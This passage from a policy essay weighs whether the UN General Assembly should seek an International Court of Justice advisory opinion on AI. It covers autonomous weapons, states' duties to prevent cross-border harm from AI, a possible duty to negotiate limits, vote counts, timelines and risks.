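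Where there is little existing law, the Commission has an advantage over the Court because it can propose new rules. It can be very slow, and took more than forty years to finish its articles on state responsibility in 2001. But it drafted a statute for an international criminal court about two years after the Assembly asked for one in 1992. Governments would still have to negotiate and join the AI treaty, and a state with a large AI industry could stay out. In 2025 the Assembly chose something milder, the scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI governance.

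Another alternative for autonomous weapons is to negotiate a treaty without the states that oppose one. The current talks are in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where any country can block a decision. Before a conference there in November 2026, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on new rules. Nearly 100 countries backed negotiations on a binding ban, according to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026). The conference agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to the Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

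Those countries could take the subject to the Assembly, as the supporters of the nuclear ban treaty did in 2016. A coalition that can win a vote to ask the Court can probably also win a vote to start negotiations, which would bring it closer to the rules it wants. The advantage of an opinion is that it could describe humanitarian law that already binds Russia and the United States, whereas a treaty would bind only the states that joined it.

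### How many states would vote for a request

| Resolution | For | Against | Abstaining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Autonomous weapons, December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 |
| Autonomous weapons, First Committee, November 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 |
| Human control of nuclear command systems that use AI, 2025 | 118 | 9 | 44 |
| Russian draft on civilian AI governance, Second Committee, November 2026 | 79 | 57 | 47 |

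The 2024 figures come from Perrin (2025), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems & International Law*, and the 2025 committee vote comes from Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. Support has held up since. The same group's *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* apparently refers to the autumn 2026 vote.

The resolution on nuclear command, printed in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026*, demands that humans keep control of the systems through which leaders would order a nuclear strike. It also urges nuclear-armed states to declare that AI will never independently initiate a decision to strike. Although the demand sounds modest, nearly fifty fewer states voted for it than for the 2024 resolution on autonomous weapons. The Assembly put the subject on its agenda again for 2026.

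States that vote for a resolution on AI would not necessarily vote to ask the Court about it. In October 2003 the Assembly voted 144 to 4 to demand that Israel stop building its barrier in occupied territory, but seven weeks later only 90 states voted to ask the Court about the barrier. If a request on AI lost support at the same rate, one on autonomous weapons would get about 105 votes, and one as divisive as the nuclear command text would get about 75. Either would pass if most of the other governments abstained. These are rough guesses from a single case, and a request that accused nobody might do better.

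The vote on the Russian draft suggests that a resolution's sponsor can cost it support. The draft is modest. It would affirm the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss non-military AI in development. Yet 57 states opposed it in the Second Committee, which deals with economic questions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), from a Russian state outlet, gives 42 abstentions, not 47. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, said its objections were mainly procedural.

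A request that split the Assembly in the same way would pass by 79 votes to 57, but it would fail if opponents persuaded the Assembly to require a two-thirds majority. Its sponsors would do better to recruit a group of states like Vanuatu's, led by a small state with no AI industry.

### Where governments stand

The United States would almost certainly vote against requesting an opinion on AI. In 2024 it supported the UN General Assembly resolution *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications*, which affirms that international law applies throughout the life of an AI system, from design to use. But a year later it voted against a similar resolution, along with Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia. It warned of "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control" over the technology, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose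 UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

China is harder to predict. Its UN ambassador, Fu Cong, has called the UN "the most representative and most inclusive international forum" for governing AI. He also expressed support for a possible Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, according to Oneindia's *UN Adopts Resolution with China and US Support*. China let the climate request pass without objecting. But it does not accept the Court's compulsory jurisdiction, and a question about advanced AI would concern its companies more than those of almost any other country. It would probably abstain, or stay silent if nobody called a vote.

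The two governments also announced a dialogue on AI in September 2026, and President Trump said after meeting President Xi in Shenzhen in November that some "joint guardrails" were needed. They could now tell the Assembly that they are dealing with the danger themselves and that a court case would interfere, much as the nuclear powers did in 1994.

Russia resists limits on weapons but wants the UN to play a larger part in civilian AI. Advocacy groups blamed it more than any other country for the weak result in Geneva. Its deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, told Sputnik that supporters of Russia's draft did not want "a handful of states and corporations" to dictate their digital future. Russia might therefore oppose a question about weapons and support one whose answer would mostly burden American and Chinese developers.

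European governments are split on weapons. Austria, Belgium and Ireland want a treaty, while Britain and France have nuclear forces to protect from new rules. On civilian AI, European governments have been cautious about procedure. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, objected that the Russian draft tried to influence a separate UN process before the real discussions began. Europeans usually abstain on contested requests to the Court, but several co-sponsored the climate request after long consultations.

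Most of the votes would have to come from developing countries, which have become much more interested in AI. In the Assembly's general debate of September 2026, 128 of 194 delegations raised it, compared with five delegations four years earlier. More delegations spoke about AI than about climate change, according to Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026). But many of these governments worry at least as much about being left behind as about losing control of AI. Cuba supported the Russian draft because it wants developing countries to help create the technology and write its rules. Zambia abstained because poorer countries had no secure funding to take part in the next global dialogue.

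Developing countries could see a request that mentioned only dangers as an excuse to deny them advanced AI. Vanuatu faced a similar problem with its request for an opinion on climate change, and put its concern about climate finance in the preamble. Sponsors of a request on AI could mention access to the technology there too.

### A question on autonomous weapons

The sponsors could ask:

> What obligations do States have under international law, in particular international humanitarian law, when they develop, acquire or use weapons that can select and attack targets without further human intervention?

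They could also use an agreed definition to avoid a dispute over which weapons the question covers. Nearly 130 countries accepted a text defining lethal autonomous weapons in September 2026, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

Opponents would say that the Court must not disturb the Geneva talks, and that a category running from missile defences to drones that hunt people is too broad to judge in the abstract. The Court rejected both kinds of objection in 1996. The wording of the question also helps answer the second, since judges can list the rules without ruling on every weapon.

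The judges would probably confirm that humanitarian law applies in full and find no general ban. That would fit the ICRC's view (2026) that existing law "does not provide all the answers".

The Court is most likely to declare a *non liquet*, a finding that the law gives no clear answer, on how much human control the law requires. Some judges might hold that a person must approve every strike on human beings, and others that a commander need only set limits in advance. A country fighting a stronger invader could also argue that its survival depends on autonomous drones, because jamming cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot, and a drone that can finish its attack alone may be the only kind that works. An argument about survival helped lead the Court to leave a question unanswered in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons.

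Here, though, the judges would have an easier option. They could hold that a commander must keep enough control to obey the law in the circumstances, and leave the details to states. That answer would be vague, but most of the judges could probably support it.

### A question on preventing harm

For the most powerful civilian systems, the climate request is a better model than the nuclear one:

> What obligations do States have under international law to prevent AI systems developed or operated within their jurisdiction or control from causing serious harm in other States, including where the harm may be irreversible and the scientific evidence is incomplete?

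This draft names no country, company or incident. If a request concerned one government's failure to stop a particular attack, that government could argue that the Assembly was sending a dispute to the Court without the government's consent. The draft also leaves out human extinction, because mentioning it would lead governments to argue about how likely it is instead of about their duties.

The main objection would be that the judges were making law. The United States denies that a general duty of due diligence binds states in cyberspace, and it would say the same about AI. The Court probably would not refuse the request on that ground, but the objection could divide the judges on the answer.

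The judges would agree most easily about known attacks from a state's territory and least easily about loss of control of AI, so a unanimous opinion like the one on climate change would be unlikely.

An opinion could turn out badly in two ways. The judges might say that they cannot determine whether the duty to prevent harm covers loss of control (a *non liquet*), and both sides could go on arguing. Much worse, they might find that no such duty exists, which governments could quote for decades when refusing to regulate.

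The wording lets the judges avoid both, because they can list the obligations they find and say nothing about the rest. They could not do this with a yes-or-no question, such as whether states may lawfully allow companies to build superintelligent AI. After the Kosovo opinion, the sponsors of such a question would have to expect the Court to reply that no rule forbids it.

Even careful drafting can't fully control what the Court answers, because the Court interprets the question for itself, as Judge Yusuf complained in the climate case. If the judges read "AI systems" broadly, they might spend much of the opinion on privacy or discrimination, where the law is better developed.

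### A question on negotiating limits

The simplest question the Assembly could ask is whether states must negotiate limits on dangerous AI. The Court would probably say no, because in 1996 it based the duty to negotiate nuclear disarmament on Article VI of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and AI has no equivalent treaty.

In a later lawsuit, Bolivia, which had lost its coast to Chile in a nineteenth-century war, claimed that Chile had a duty to negotiate Bolivian access to the Pacific. It cited decades of talks, Chilean statements and resolutions of the Organization of American States. In 2018 the International Court of Justice held by twelve votes to three that none of these had created a legal obligation to negotiate. It also rejected the argument that the UN Charter's general duty to settle disputes peacefully created one. On that reasoning, neither the Assembly's AI resolutions nor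 Trump's remark about guardrails would oblige anyone to negotiate.

A softer version has a better chance:

> What does the duty to co-operate require of States regarding AI systems that could cause catastrophic harm in several States, including in relation to negotiations on limits to such systems?

Opponents would object that this assumes a duty they do not accept. The judges would check the assumption for themselves, as they did with the claims about Israel in 2024. The judges would probably find at least a modest duty to share information and hold talks in good faith, but not a duty to reach an agreement.

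The risk of a *non liquet* is therefore small, but so is the likely gain. The United States and China could say that their bilateral dialogue already satisfies the duty to co-operate. Other governments could reasonably reply that the danger affects every state, so the duty is hard to meet in talks that exclude nearly all of them.

If a coalition did go to the Court, it could combine this question with the one on preventing harm, since the climate request also had two parts. It should keep autonomous weapons separate, because including them would bring the major military powers' objections into a case about civilian AI, and the UN's scientific panel cannot supply evidence on those weapons.

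### How long an answer would take

| Request | Time to the opinion | If the opinion had come in December 2026, the request would date from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Israel's barrier | 7 months | May 2026 |
| Aid to the Palestinian territories | 10 months | February 2026 |
| Nuclear weapons | 19 months | May 2025 |
| Climate change | 28 months | August 2024 |
| Right to strike | 30 months | June 2024 |

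In August 2024 OpenAI had not yet released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, and the UN had no scientific panel on AI. If a case on AI moved at the pace of the climate case, the judges would be reading about systems that companies had already replaced, because governments file most of their evidence early in the proceedings. Security threats develop even faster. According to EconoTimes, a Microsoft executive told the UN Security Council in November 2026 that the median time from discovering a security weakness to a working attack was under 24 hours.

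The campaign before the request also takes time. The World Court Project began in 1992 and got its opinion in 1996. Vanuatu announced its plan in 2021 and got its opinion in 2025. A coalition that started in early 2027 and took as long would have an answer around the end of 2030.

The Assembly can ask the judges to hurry, but the judges do not always do so. It requested the nuclear opinion "urgently". In December 2024 it requested the opinion on aid "with the utmost urgency" (United Nations, 2024) and received it in ten months. That case and the barrier case each concerned an emergency in one place, and the Court allowed only one round of written statements. A question about every state's duties on AI would attract far more participants, many of whom would want to respond to each other's statements. I think an opinion would realistically take a year and a half, and finishing in less than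 a year would require the judges to cut the written stage short.

The delay would be less of a problem for the Court's statement of the law than for its findings of fact. The duty of due diligence becomes stricter as evidence of danger grows, so an opinion that explained it in general terms could apply to models that did not exist when the judges wrote it. The sponsors should not ask the Court to judge particular models or safety techniques, because those findings could be out of date by the time it delivered them. But an opinion that came after irreversible harm would be of little use, even if it stated the law accurately.

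### What the sponsors could gain

An opinion would give governments a common legal starting point. The 2024 resolution on military AI affirms that international law "applies to matters governed by it", without specifying what those matters are. The Court could be more specific by holding, for instance, that a state must investigate credible warnings that someone on its territory is using AI to attack hospitals abroad. A government that ignored such warnings could then no longer say that international law did not address the matter.

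An opinion is less certain to help lawsuits in national courts. Carnegie Endowment (2026) observes that the climate opinion's impact will depend on the advocates, policymakers and courts who use it. The courts most likely to use an opinion on AI are mostly outside the countries where the leading developers are based. American courts refused to enforce the NPT's disarmament clause when the Marshall Islands sued, and Chinese courts are unlikely to order their government to restrain a strategic industry.

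European courts might be more receptive. They could require governments to regulate AI products sold in Europe, and developers would have to comply to sell there. Such regulation would do little about a dangerous system that an American company trained and used only internally.

An opinion is even less likely to persuade the leading states to negotiate, since even the Court's unanimous finding in 1996 did not bring the nuclear powers to talks on eliminating their arsenals. An opinion on AI could more plausibly help other states organise. They could propose a yearly follow-up resolution and campaign for a treaty whether the Court found duties or gaps in the law. Duties would need detailed rules, and gaps would need filling, as Austria argued about nuclear weapons in 2014.

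### What could go wrong

The greatest danger of asking the Court is that it might find that no rule exists. Today a government that wants to regulate AI can argue that it has a duty to protect other countries, and no ruling contradicts it. If the Court rejected that argument, the government's opponents could cite the Court's opinion. States could still make new law by treaty, but until they did, campaigners would be without an argument they can make today.

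A backlash by the leading AI states is also likely, though how much damage it would do is uncertain. The United States already opposes much of the UN's work on AI, so it has limited support left to withdraw. China's reaction matters more because it has backed a central role for the UN, and a request that seemed aimed at its companies could give it a reason to deal only with Washington. Small states that sponsored the request might face pressure over aid or trade, which Palau's coalition reportedly feared when it worked on its climate request.

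A request to the Court could delay treaty talks on autonomous weapons, which is a serious concern. The Geneva mandate runs until 2028. If the Assembly asked in late 2027 and the Court took as long as it did over nuclear weapons, the opinion would arrive in mid-2029, and governments that wanted to stall could argue throughout 2028 that the talks should wait for it. Opponents of the 1994 request made similar predictions about the test-ban talks, which succeeded anyway. But the major powers wanted that treaty, whereas Russia and the United States do not want binding rules on autonomous weapons.

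Supporters of such a treaty would therefore do better to push for negotiations first and turn to the Court only if the Geneva process fails. There are no comparable treaty talks on advanced civilian AI for a request to delay, so asking about it would have fewer diplomatic drawbacks and could add more. But the Court would also have the least law to apply to that question. The sponsors could wait for more national laws and more findings from the scientific panel before asking, but each year of waiting would further delay an answer that is already likely to be late.
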